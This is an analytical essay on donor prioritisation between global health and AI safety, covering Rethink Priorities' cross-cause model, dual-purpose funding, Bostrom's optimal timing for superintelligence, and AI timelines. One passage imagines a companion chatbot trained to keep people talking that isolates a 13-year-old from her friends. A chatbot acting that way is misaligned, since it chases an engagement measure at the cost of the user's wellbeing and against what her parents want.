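For each fund, Rethink Priorities estimates how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that falls as more money arrives. It uses the fund's own data where possible and otherwise relies on existing research and expert opinion. The comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a post about the first round of grants, show how rough these estimates can be. In them, Laura Duffy, one of the researchers, explained how she used two figures for The Humane League, an animal charity, to estimate how many hens cage-free campaigns help per dollar. An outside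 evaluator put the charity's 2025 work at 11 hens per dollar, with a range from 2 to 44, and the charity reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, because it left out the benefit of making reforms happen sooner. She then cut it by 70%, which she called a rough guess, because she expected the next dollar to do less than past dollars had. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced about 10 hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29.

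Vasco Grilo pointed out that the outside evaluator's figure was also an average and probably needed reducing too. Reducing it by 70% would roughly halve the combined estimate. Duffy agreed that the effect of the next dollar was what mattered, but the best estimates she could find were averages. An error of that size would matter a good deal in a choice between two hen charities, though it is tiny compared with the differences that come from the model's moral assumptions.

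### Worldviews, returns and AI

The estimates for each fund stay in their own units at first, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. A worldview converts them into a single score. In the version that Rethink Priorities launched in May, a worldview consisted of:

- a moral weight for each kind of benefit, with a year of human life counting as 1
- a discount factor for each of six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years
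- one of eight attitudes to risk
- a discount on every fund except the AI fund, to allow for the chance that an AI catastrophe cuts short the good the others do.

Rethink Priorities assigned a credence, or degree of confidence, to each of 14 worldviews. Anything more than 100 years away had no weight in five of the worldviews, which together received 30% of the credence.

The model then allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that just received money, using curves that Rethink Priorities drew up with outside experts and fund managers. It repeats this process under nine rules for combining worldviews, including the bargaining and expected-choiceworthiness rules described earlier. The final split is an average of the nine results, weighted by Rethink Priorities' confidence in each rule.

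The fund's first round distributed a little over $700,000, about 0.35% of the $200 million. Rethink Priorities explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that each gift becomes part of a "megadonor", and that the best way to split the megadonor's money depends on the total. This makes sense if donors with similar views do give around $200 million between them. If they don't, $700,000 is too little to reduce returns much in any of the eight funds, and disagreement between worldviews is the stronger reason to divide it.

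The discount for AI was 40%, which was meant to cover both extinction and the possibility that AI makes existing charities' work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he chose the figure without a rigorous model, after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritisation, some of them at AI companies.

Rethink Priorities has since revised several of these steps, as its *Methodology* explains. Each fund now has its own multiplier for the effects of AI, which replaces the single discount. The multiplier can be above 1 if AI is likely to make a fund's work more effective. The model handles extinction separately. Two factors replace the old time discount, one for effects that fade and the other for doubt about whether distant effects are good or bad. The model also now separates the chance that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does,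 so that helping hens can count as a gamble under a cautious worldview. It uses six rules for combining worldviews instead of nine.

### One worldview from start to finish

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* follows some simplified examples through the model, using data from March 2026. (The Donor Compass is a public version of the model for people who want to enter their own assumptions.) The first worldview values only humans. A year of life counts as 1, a year of disability averted as 0.8, and doubling one person's income for a year as 0.3. The discount factors for the six periods fall from 1 to 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and finally 0.10. This worldview is risk-neutral and has no discount for AI. For each kind of benefit:

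score = moral weight × sum over periods of (benefit in the period × discount factor)

GiveWell's entry for lives saved is 11,706 life-years in the first period, then 910, 325, 65, 0 and 0. The score for that benefit is therefore:

1 × (11,706 × 1 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.70) ≈ 12,900

These figures appear to be life-years per $1 million. At $5,000 a life, $1 million saves 200 children, and the roughly 13,000 life-years in GiveWell's entry would give each child 65 years. Including the benefits of reduced disability and higher incomes brings GiveWell's score to 20,024.

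The catastrophic-risk funds score far higher because their scores include a share of all the generations who might live if humanity survives. Their entries for the period beyond 500 years are around 10³² life-years. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives comes to 10²⁶ life-years even if everyone lives to 100, about a millionth as many. Discounting these entries by 90% makes no practical difference.

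The second column of scores in the table comes from a worldview that differs only in its attitude to risk. It is "upside-sceptical", meaning that it largely ignores the most optimistic results. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight of an outcome at percentile p is:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

This falls to about 22% at the 98th percentile and 1% at the 99th, and the model sets it to zero from the 99.9th.

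| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (nuclear weapons) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview (AI) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score barely changes, because its best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones. The scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds go from very positive to very negative. Rethink Priorities says this is because the model treats their most likely outcome as slightly harmful. That seems an understatement for the AI fund, whose loss in the second column is about 25 times its gain in the first. Its two scores imply that the best 2% or 3% of simulations add about 2.8 × 10³¹ and the rest subtract about 2.7 × 10³¹. Because its risk-neutral score is the small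 difference between these two huge numbers, a modest change in how often AI grants backfire could make it negative or multiply it several times.

The next table shows the budgets that result from these scores in Rethink Priorities' examples. The animal-welfare worldview in the last row is also upside-sceptical and gives a chicken's suffering a weight of 0.4.

| Credence in each worldview | Budget | Rule | Result |
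|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral 100% | $10m | None needed | Biosecurity 100% |
| Risk-neutral 100% | $100m | None needed | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| Upside-sceptical 100% | $10m | None needed | GiveWell 100% |
| Risk-neutral 20%, upside-sceptical 80% | $10m | In proportion to credence | GiveWell 80%, biosecurity 20% |
| Risk-neutral 20%, upside-sceptical 80% | $10m | Highest expected choiceworthiness | Biosecurity 100% |
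| Risk-neutral 70%, upside-sceptical 30% | $100m | In proportion to credence | Biosecurity 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |
| Risk-neutral 45%, animal welfare 40%, upside-sceptical 15% | $100m | In proportion to credence | Animal welfare 40%, biosecurity 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

AI safety receives nothing in any of these examples. On the risk-neutral worldview, this is because biosecurity scores about ten times higher in the model, not because of caution or valuing present people more than future ones. A discount for AI catastrophe would have to exceed 90% before the AI fund overtook biosecurity for the first dollar. If the donor averages the two human-focused worldviews by expected choiceworthiness, the AI fund's score is positive only if she is more than 96% confident in the risk-neutral one. Biosecurity beats GiveWell under the same rule if that confidence is above about 4%.

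In the proportional examples, GiveWell's share equals the credence that the user gives to the upside-sceptical worldview, so a credence of 30% produces a share of 30%. The model calculates that this worldview favours GiveWell and that the risk-neutral one should move on to reducing nuclear risk once biosecurity has received enough funding, but the user sets the division between saving children and preventing catastrophe. The two worldviews in the 70/30 portfolio place the same value on a child's life and differ only over whether to trust the top few per cent of simulations, although Rethink Priorities describes the portfolio as the product of genuine moral uncertainty instead of arbitrary splitting.

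### The recommended split

With all 14 worldviews and nine rules, the May 2026 allocation gave 46% to animal welfare, leaving 54% for global health and catastrophic risks together. The 46% figure comes from a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement, and Davis did not dispute it when he replied. Rethink Priorities updates the split on the fund's website as its data and assumptions change, so the percentages can go out of date quickly.

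A donor using the model to choose between nets and alignment would therefore have seen nearly half her money go to animals. Rethink Priorities gives three reasons: most of the individuals who can plausibly suffer are animals, some campaigns help a great many of them at low cost, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The model doesn't give all the money to animals, partly because some worldviews place little weight on them or place more weight on future people. Global health funds can also absorb more money than animal funds before their returns fall.

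Rethink Priorities warns against reading the split too precisely, and says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single one because a fund has to decide where each dollar goes. It is least confident about how to divide money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, which, according to the fund's homepage, depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk there is in each area. The model is therefore weakest on how much AI safety should get, even for someone who has already decided to give to reducing catastrophic risks.

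### Which assumptions move it

Rethink Priorities' analysis suggests that three beliefs matter at least as much as the cost-effectiveness estimates: how much animals count, how to treat risk, and whether anyone can foresee the far-off effects of their actions. The organisation has promised a detailed sensitivity analysis since the launch. Until that appears, the best evidence on these points comes from the worked examples and the researchers' answers to questions.

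The AI discount had surprisingly little effect. Davis said raising it from 40% to 90% barely changed animal welfare's share and did not give AI safety much more. Total funding for catastrophic risks fell, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. He attributed the discount's small effect to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the rules for combining worldviews. Under a worldview averse to long shots, they still get no funding even if everything else becomes less effective.

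Small changes in the weight given to invertebrates can shift the result a lot because there are so many of them. In the Donor Compass's short quiz, the lowest option above zero counted a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. A user who thought shrimp mattered, but far less than that, had to either overstate their view or say that shrimp don't matter at all. Grilo objected that someone could reasonably choose a much lower weight, since a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person. Rethink Priorities agreed that more low options could be useful and pointed him to the advanced version.

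The enormous scores for catastrophic-risk funds depend on the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad disputes. Duffy said the model largely adopts this hypothesis because it makes the calculations manageable and is common among people who work on these risks, whose field she wanted to represent in a way they would consider fair. She accepted that risk might instead stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly, and called the model's omission of these possibilities a weakness.

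Which effects a model counts also matters. Grilo argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use to grow feed, and so may affect ants and termites in the soil more than hens. Duffy replied that the team had no good way to model such side effects for every fund. Grilo found this hard to reconcile with the team modelling effects more than 500 years away. Duffy answered that researchers already have methods for estimating the value of preventing extinction and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad.

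The model also leaves out most of the ways causes and donors might influence one another. It doesn't account for other funders giving more or less in response to the Cross-Cause Fund's grants, or for one programme indirectly benefiting another. It can divide a fixed sum between causes, but it can't be used to determine whether giving to one cause increases or reduces what the others receive.

The model also can't test the moral views it starts from. It has to reduce every option to a single number, which suits theories that add up good and bad consequences. Rethink Priorities says it represents other theories, such as those based on duties, only by approximating what they would probably recommend. A model like this can help two people who disagree about bed nets and AI safety see that they really disagree about risk, or that a number they were arguing over hardly matters. But more simulations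 won't settle a disagreement about how far to trust a one-in-fifty chance.

### Who chose the numbers

Nick Laing, another commenter on the announcement, thought the work impressive but argued that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needed a more balanced team, especially now that it was directing donations. He used Claude, an AI model, to rank the researchers' interests from their public work, and concluded that the team leaned heavily towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. He said that half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health.

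Davis answered that he would not call any effective altruist organisation unbiased on this question, including his own, which published its assumptions for that reason. He said the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had begun her effective altruism career in global health research, and Davis had started a global health charity. Global health researchers had also commented on the model's assumptions. He had heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three causes, and he asked Laing to point to particular numbers that looked wrong.

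Laing was not satisfied. He had taken the names from a team page that the fund's website linked to, and van Schoubroeck's role did not seem to be listed anywhere. He also declined to debate the numbers, because his point was about the people who had picked them. He admitted that his evidence was weak, and a researcher's background doesn't prove that any particular assumption is wrong. Still, asking critics to find a specific mistake works better for some inputs than for others. Grilo could check the hens-per-dollar figure against its sources, but no source can show that the "clueless" worldviews deserve 30% of the credence instead of 50%, so it matters whose judgement a donor relies on for inputs like that. Laing made a related point about the comparison between humans and animals, which depends on a single research project, Rethink Priorities' own work on animals' moral weights.

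Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together run five of the eight funds, and it has done commissioned research for GiveWell. It discloses these ties, and says it has no direct role in their grantmaking and assesses each fund independently.

Donors could judge the effect of all this more easily if a second team built its own model from scratch. Any results the two models shared would depend less on who had chosen the numbers, and donors could trace any differences to the assumptions responsible. Laing and Davis both said they would like other groups to do this.

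## Can the same work serve both causes?

Rethink Priorities' model leaves out any good that a health programme might do for AI safety, or an AI safety programme for health. If those side benefits were large, a funder could serve both causes with the same money and would have less need to split it between them.

The claim that saving children does not compete with aligning AI has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that a person or a movement can pursue both causes. Any donor can do this by splitting their donations, and diminishing returns can make it wise. The strong version is that work on one cause advances the other, so that an alignment grant also saves children, or a bed net also makes the long-run future safer. Only the strong version would remove the need to choose. Even then, a project that helps both causes a little may do less for each than two projects that each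 help one cause a lot.

### When a dual-purpose project is worth funding

Suppose that, for a given budget, the best health programme scores 100 for health and 0 for AI safety, and the best safety programme scores 0 for health and 100 for AI safety. A funder who splits the budget equally between them gets 50 for each cause. A dual-purpose project with the same budget beats that split if it scores 60 for each cause, but not if it scores 40. This comparison doesn't require a common scale, because 60 is more than 50 on each cause's own measure.

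| How the funder spends the budget | Health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each specialist | 50 | 50 |
| All on a 60/60 project | 60 | 60 |
| All on a 40/40 project | 40 | 40 |
| 80% on the health specialist, 20% on the safety specialist | 80 | 20 |
| Two-thirds on the health specialist, one-third on the 60/60 project | 87 | 20 |

If returns are constant, a project passes this test when its scores add up to more than 100. A project that scores 90 and 15 passes, but one that scores 60 and 30 fails. A passing project can also improve an unequal split, as the last rows of the table show. The funder who would have given 80% to health can do more for health and just as much for AI safety by funding the 60/60 project instead of the safety specialist.

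A donor who cares only about children should still choose the health specialist, which scores 100 for children against the dual-purpose project's 60. The test gets harder to pass if the specialists do some good for each other's cause. If each scores 10 there instead of 0, an even split between them yields 55 and 55, and a project that scores 52 and 52 no longer passes.

### Suspicious convergence

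The scores in such a test come from people who may already favour one of the projects. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, imagined Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and Eleanor has reason to suspect that he chose the opera first and then looked for arguments.

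Lewis's point is partly statistical. If 100 projects had unrelated scores for two goals, the best project for one goal would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best for the other. Scores for different good causes are probably related, much as fast runners tend to throw further than average. But the fastest sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower, because athletes at that level train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance matters too, because many people run nearly as fast as the champion and one of them will probably throw better.

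Lewis was especially wary of donors who come to accept that the far future matters most and then conclude that the poverty charity they already supported is the best way to improve it. These donors often object that direct work on the future is speculative, without asking whether the charity's effects on the future are any less so. If a donor believed that bed nets improve the future mainly by making governments more stable, they should look for the health programmes that do most for stability, and those would probably not be the ones that save the most children. Lewis admitted that he had once made the same sort of argument for global poverty work.

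The warning also applies to a supporter of alignment who says that alignment work is the best way to help poor children. Lewis could not think of good examples of this, and suggested that his own bias might be the reason. He also stressed that biased people can be right, and that a project chosen for one cause will often be fairly good for another. A 60/60 project need not be the best at anything, so his warning doesn't rule one out. But it is a reason to have the two scores estimated separately, preferably by people with no stake in the answer.

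### Protecting children alive today

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill every child, so reducing that risk saves children in expectation. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save an expected 80,000 people alive today. Roughly one person in twelve is under five, so fewer than 7,000 of them would be young children. The same money spent on bed nets would save 200,000. AI safety spending would have to reduce the risk by about 30 times as much to save as many young children as nets do.

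AI safety work also protects the children whom bed nets have already saved, but this shared benefit is small. Cutting the probability of a fatal AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 would save, on average, two of the 200,000 children saved by nets.

### Medicine for poor countries

Aligned AI might do more for children by speeding up medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could find cures for all diseases. But many of the children who die young lack protection or treatment that already exists. Some still die of malaria because they don't have a bed net, which costs $6 to deliver. New treatments would have to reach the same families through the same clinics.

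Coefficient Giving addressed this problem in a 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the announcement, programme officer Mousa wrote that global health philanthropy had historically assumed that the future would be relatively continuous with the past. The grantmaker expected to award $10–30 million and took applications until 21 August.

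Coefficient Giving describes one future in which AI compresses decades of progress in biology into a few years. AI would speed up reading the literature and designing molecules much more than clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. Drugs could then pile up waiting for approval and distribution, and poor countries might wait longest. Trial sites and capable regulators take years to build, so Coefficient Giving wants to start early. Its suggestions include a new organisation to work out who should own and pay for drugs that AI discovers, and another to make randomised trials cheaper by using data from mobile payments and satellites.

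The call also covers incomes. AI might produce enough growth to make ending poverty technically possible, but the poor might not get a share. Or it might take over the call-centre and software jobs that have helped some countries grow richer, leaving their governments with less tax revenue to spend on health. Coefficient Giving offered to fund research on tax systems that could withstand such changes, and work to help governments redesign their cash payments to poor households.

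The call excludes projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education, which the grantmaker funds elsewhere. It also leaves catastrophic risks to a separate fund. So although the call has AI in its title, it is close to a specialist health programme on the 100-point test. It does nothing to align AI, and much of the work it funds would be wasted if AI caused a catastrophe or changed little.

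This preparation and alignment work make each other more valuable. An aligned AI that designs a new vaccine does little for a child in a country where nobody can test or approve it, and a well-staffed regulator will have little extra to approve if the AI never works safely. Funders therefore have a reason to support both, though they still have to pay for each separately. Spending on the preparation is small so far, since even $30 million is only about a ninth of GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo.

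### Defences against pandemics

Defence against pandemics is a better candidate for work that serves both causes. Systems that detect a new virus early and produce vaccines quickly would protect children from natural outbreaks. They would also help against engineered outbreaks, which Bostrom thinks specialised AI could make more likely by helping more people produce bioweapons.

The best spending for each purpose may still be different. Someone who wants to save children will look first at the diseases that already kill many of them every year, while someone trying to prevent extinction will prepare for a virus worse than any in history, perhaps by stockpiling protective equipment so that people can keep water and electricity running. A cheap test for many known and unknown viruses might serve both purposes. But pandemic defence would block only one route from AI to catastrophe and would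 leave alignment unsolved. Bed nets also do more good per dollar than pandemic defence on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives.

### Present harms and later risks

The same work might reduce both the harm AI already does and the risk of extinction, though some critics see talk of extinction as a distraction from that harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) trace possible routes from present harm to extinction in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could push countries into building or using weapons that do.

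They think existing AI may act in a similar way by changing who has power over whom. If governments believe they are in an AI race, they may cooperate less and take fewer safety precautions. Surveillance gives a state more control over its citizens. Governments can find large technology companies hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that struggles with a dispute over news may also struggle to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system.

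Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They show that such routes are plausible, but they don't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk and largely set aside the ways AI could reduce it, so a donor can't yet turn their argument into a score.

Harms to children fit the same pattern. A remedy's benefit for AI safety depends on whether it changes how companies build and test their systems. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and a lonely 13-year-old stops seeing her friends because of it. The chatbot scores well on the company's measure while doing something her parents would never have asked for, which is the alignment problem on a small scale. A law requiring the company to test for this before release and give inspectors the results might leave a government better prepared for more capable systems. Banning under-16s from using the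 chatbot might protect children just as well but do almost nothing about later risks.

This work would also help different children. A 13-year-old who uses a chatbot is unlikely to be at risk of dying from malaria, so success here would not remove the need for bed nets.

### Healthier and richer societies

Saving lives and raising incomes may make the long-run future safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this in 2020, and Bostrom summarises his argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival matters relatively more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the "time of perils" and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raised the risk for a while.

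The opposite effect is also plausible. A richer world has more researchers and more money for computing, so it may invent dangerous technologies sooner, including misaligned AI. If safety research needs a certain number of years, however well funded it is, faster growth leaves less time for it. Which effect is larger may depend on where the growth happens. Higher incomes in rural Congo would do little to speed up AI development in California, but they would also do little to fund safety research there.

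On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on nets would have to cut existential risk by about 1 in 100,000 to rival AI safety as a way of protecting the future. It is hard to say even whether nets raise or lower that risk. Lewis had this kind of case in mind, where a donor with a strong independent reason to buy nets adds a weak one about the future. He thought the more practical links within the movement, such as shared advice on careers and on the tax rules for giving, were probably larger.

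### What slowing AI would cost

Saving lives and raising incomes might increase existential risk, but they might also reduce it. The causes conflict more clearly over whether to slow AI down. Some people who fear a catastrophe want companies to build the most capable systems more slowly, or to stop for a while, so that safety research can catch up. If those systems would have cured diseases, people they could have saved will die during the delay. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence favours much slower AI development but treats this as an important objection, since about 150,000 people die every day.

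Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean the avoidable deaths of 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be justified only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points, or about 1 in 130. If AI would have saved only a quarter of those who die, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. Delay is much easier to justify if future generations count too. On the most cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk by more than about 1 in 1.6 million.

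A slow rollout of new medicines would not remove this harm. If cures reach people ten years after the AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year. The harm is smaller only if something else is holding the cures back, such as a shortage of trial sites that would take years to fix anyway.

Young children are a minority of the people who die each day. Bostrom notes that most deaths come from ageing and other medical problems, and many of the children who die could already be saved cheaply. So slowing AI conflicts more directly with prolonging adults' lives than with the work of GiveWell's charities.

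### Bostrom's estimates of how long to wait

Bostrom's earlier writing on the vast number of people who might live in the future helped found longtermism. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. In the 2026 paper he asks what would be best for people already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

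He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of everyone's death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

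Waiting may be better than launching at once, however, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates are m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. The table applies the formula to several cases.

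| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk is 1%, even a one-year delay that removed nine-tenths of it would save only 0.9% of people, while 2.5% would die during that year. The longest delays make sense when the risk starts high and falls at a slow or moderate pace. If it falls quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the delay for very little reduction in risk.

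One input, an annual death rate of 1 in 40, makes waiting look worse than it is. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times as many as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day implies. The two differ because the formula spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are young enough to die decades from now. With an annual death rate of 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure is somewhat lower, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. For moderate risks, though, the correction can still make the best delay much longer.

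Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Caring less about distant years of life generally favours waiting longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. He therefore advises building the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should use the results to decide when to end it.

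Pausing development can be dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that avoids the danger of each new step when it stops advancing, but remains exposed to the systems it already has. In this model, pausing for another month is worthwhile only if it removes more risk from later development than it adds during the wait.

### Who would choose to wait?

People differ in how long they can wait for AI. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country loses little from a ten-year delay that makes AI much safer, but an 80-year-old or someone with cancer may not live to benefit from it. Bostrom argues that people who are poor or ill should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their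 populations are younger. He told Wired, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, that he was asking what would be best for existing people, including "the people in Bangladesh".

Bostrom is less sure about babies in poor countries. One way to decide who is worst off is to compare people's expected total lifespans, and newborns do badly by that standard where infant mortality is high. Older children and young adults there do much better because they have survived the most dangerous years. Bostrom leaves open how this affects the best date. The risk to newborns seems a weak reason to hurry, since they face the greatest danger in the next few years and existing health programmes can reduce it now.

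In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to taking such a gamble without people's informed consent. He believes that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

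Polls give some evidence of what people want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, has called for a prohibition, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Neither poll measures how many deaths from delay people would accept, or what people think in the countries where children are most likely to die.

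In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and Bostrom's calculation gives them no say in whether to take the risk of building superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He replied that he was not defending the view that only existing people matter, but that it might be one of the views represented in a moral parliament, so its implications are worth knowing. Haggstrom finds this sort of answer evasive, because policymakers may take the conclusion and ignore the qualifications.

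Other commenters questioned the options Bostrom compares. One pointed out that AI might do worse than kill people, for instance by helping a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Counting outcomes worse than death would lower the risk worth taking. Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, the Planned Obsolescence post, proposed using biotechnology to make people more intelligent instead, but admitted this would take much longer.

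Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. It might move development to less careful companies or countries. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. In all these cases, people would die because of the delay, even if it didn't make AI safer.

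A donor can support alignment research without supporting a delay, and the research may bring cures closer. In the table, when the risk starts at 50%, speeding up safety progress from 10% to 90% a year cuts the best delay from more than nine years to less than two. When the risk starts at 5%, the same change lengthens the best delay from nothing to eight months, because waiting then reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile. These figures assume that whoever controls the launch cares about everyone alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) warns that selfish developers would take larger gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of catastrophe.

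## If transformative AI may come soon, is saving children now still worth funding?

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive. Most donors have no say in that, but they must decide whether to keep paying for bed nets when AI might soon end malaria or kill the children the nets protect.

People often conflate two claims. The first is that AI safety does more good than other work, which is the argument for prioritising alignment. The second is that AI will make other work nearly worthless even by its own standards. Suppose a grant for bed nets does one unit of good and an AI safety grant does ten. The AI safety grant is better, but the nets still save as many children as before. If, however, AI is about to destroy 99% of the nets' benefit, even a donor who cares only about children's health should stop buying them. The second claim would therefore be a reason to cut even funding that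 the first doesn't affect, such as the share of a foundation's budget reserved for global health.

Forecasts of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive are decades apart. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, guesses that there is at least an even chance it will arrive within one to six years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* cites two forecasts from 2022. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave even odds by 2040, and a survey of 738 experts had a median of 2059. Conrad says that Cotra and other prominent forecasters have recently shortened their estimates.

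### Will aligned AI solve the problem anyway?

Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments that AI makes other work nearly worthless. The most hopeful is that fighting malaria now is pointless because an aligned superintelligence will eradicate it.

Even if that happened in five years, many children would die of malaria first. The researchers also question how AI would do it. Someone has to invent a treatment, make it reliable and get it to patients, and greater intelligence mainly helps with the first step. HIV drugs work extremely well, but recent political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The researchers cite an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Human laws could also block an AI that obeys them, and people would still have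 to campaign to change those laws.

The more separate things a project needs, the less likely AI is to complete it alone. Suppose a new malaria treatment needs a discovery, regulatory approval, funding and a delivery system, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready within ten years. The chance that all four are ready by then is 41%.

Malaria is still one of the easier problems for AI to solve. No industry profits from it, so nobody is likely to use AI to prolong it. Factory farming is harder because meat companies can use AI to make their farms more profitable even as campaigners use it to develop substitutes. Deployment might also be faster than the researchers expect. One reader pointed out that AI could design better production processes for lab-grown meat, and that newly rich investors could pay for many factories at once. The team conceded that production capacity was a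 weak part of its case and relied more on legal and social barriers.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety. If a superintelligence can solve malaria, perhaps it can solve alignment too, and some people hope to hand most alignment research over to AI systems. Supporters of alignment research can answer that somebody has to make those systems trustworthy before relying on them, whereas a cure for malaria can come afterwards. That is a good reason to do the safety work needed before the handover, but it doesn't justify doing research now that the AI could do better a year later.

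### Will misaligned AI make it irrelevant?

The second argument is that if AI kills everyone, it won't matter how many children had nets. The Rethink Priorities researchers compare this with nuclear war, which would also make most present work pointless, yet few people conclude that we should work only on preventing it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons, figures he has since revised slightly. The AI risk is much larger, but on his estimate the children would still probably live.

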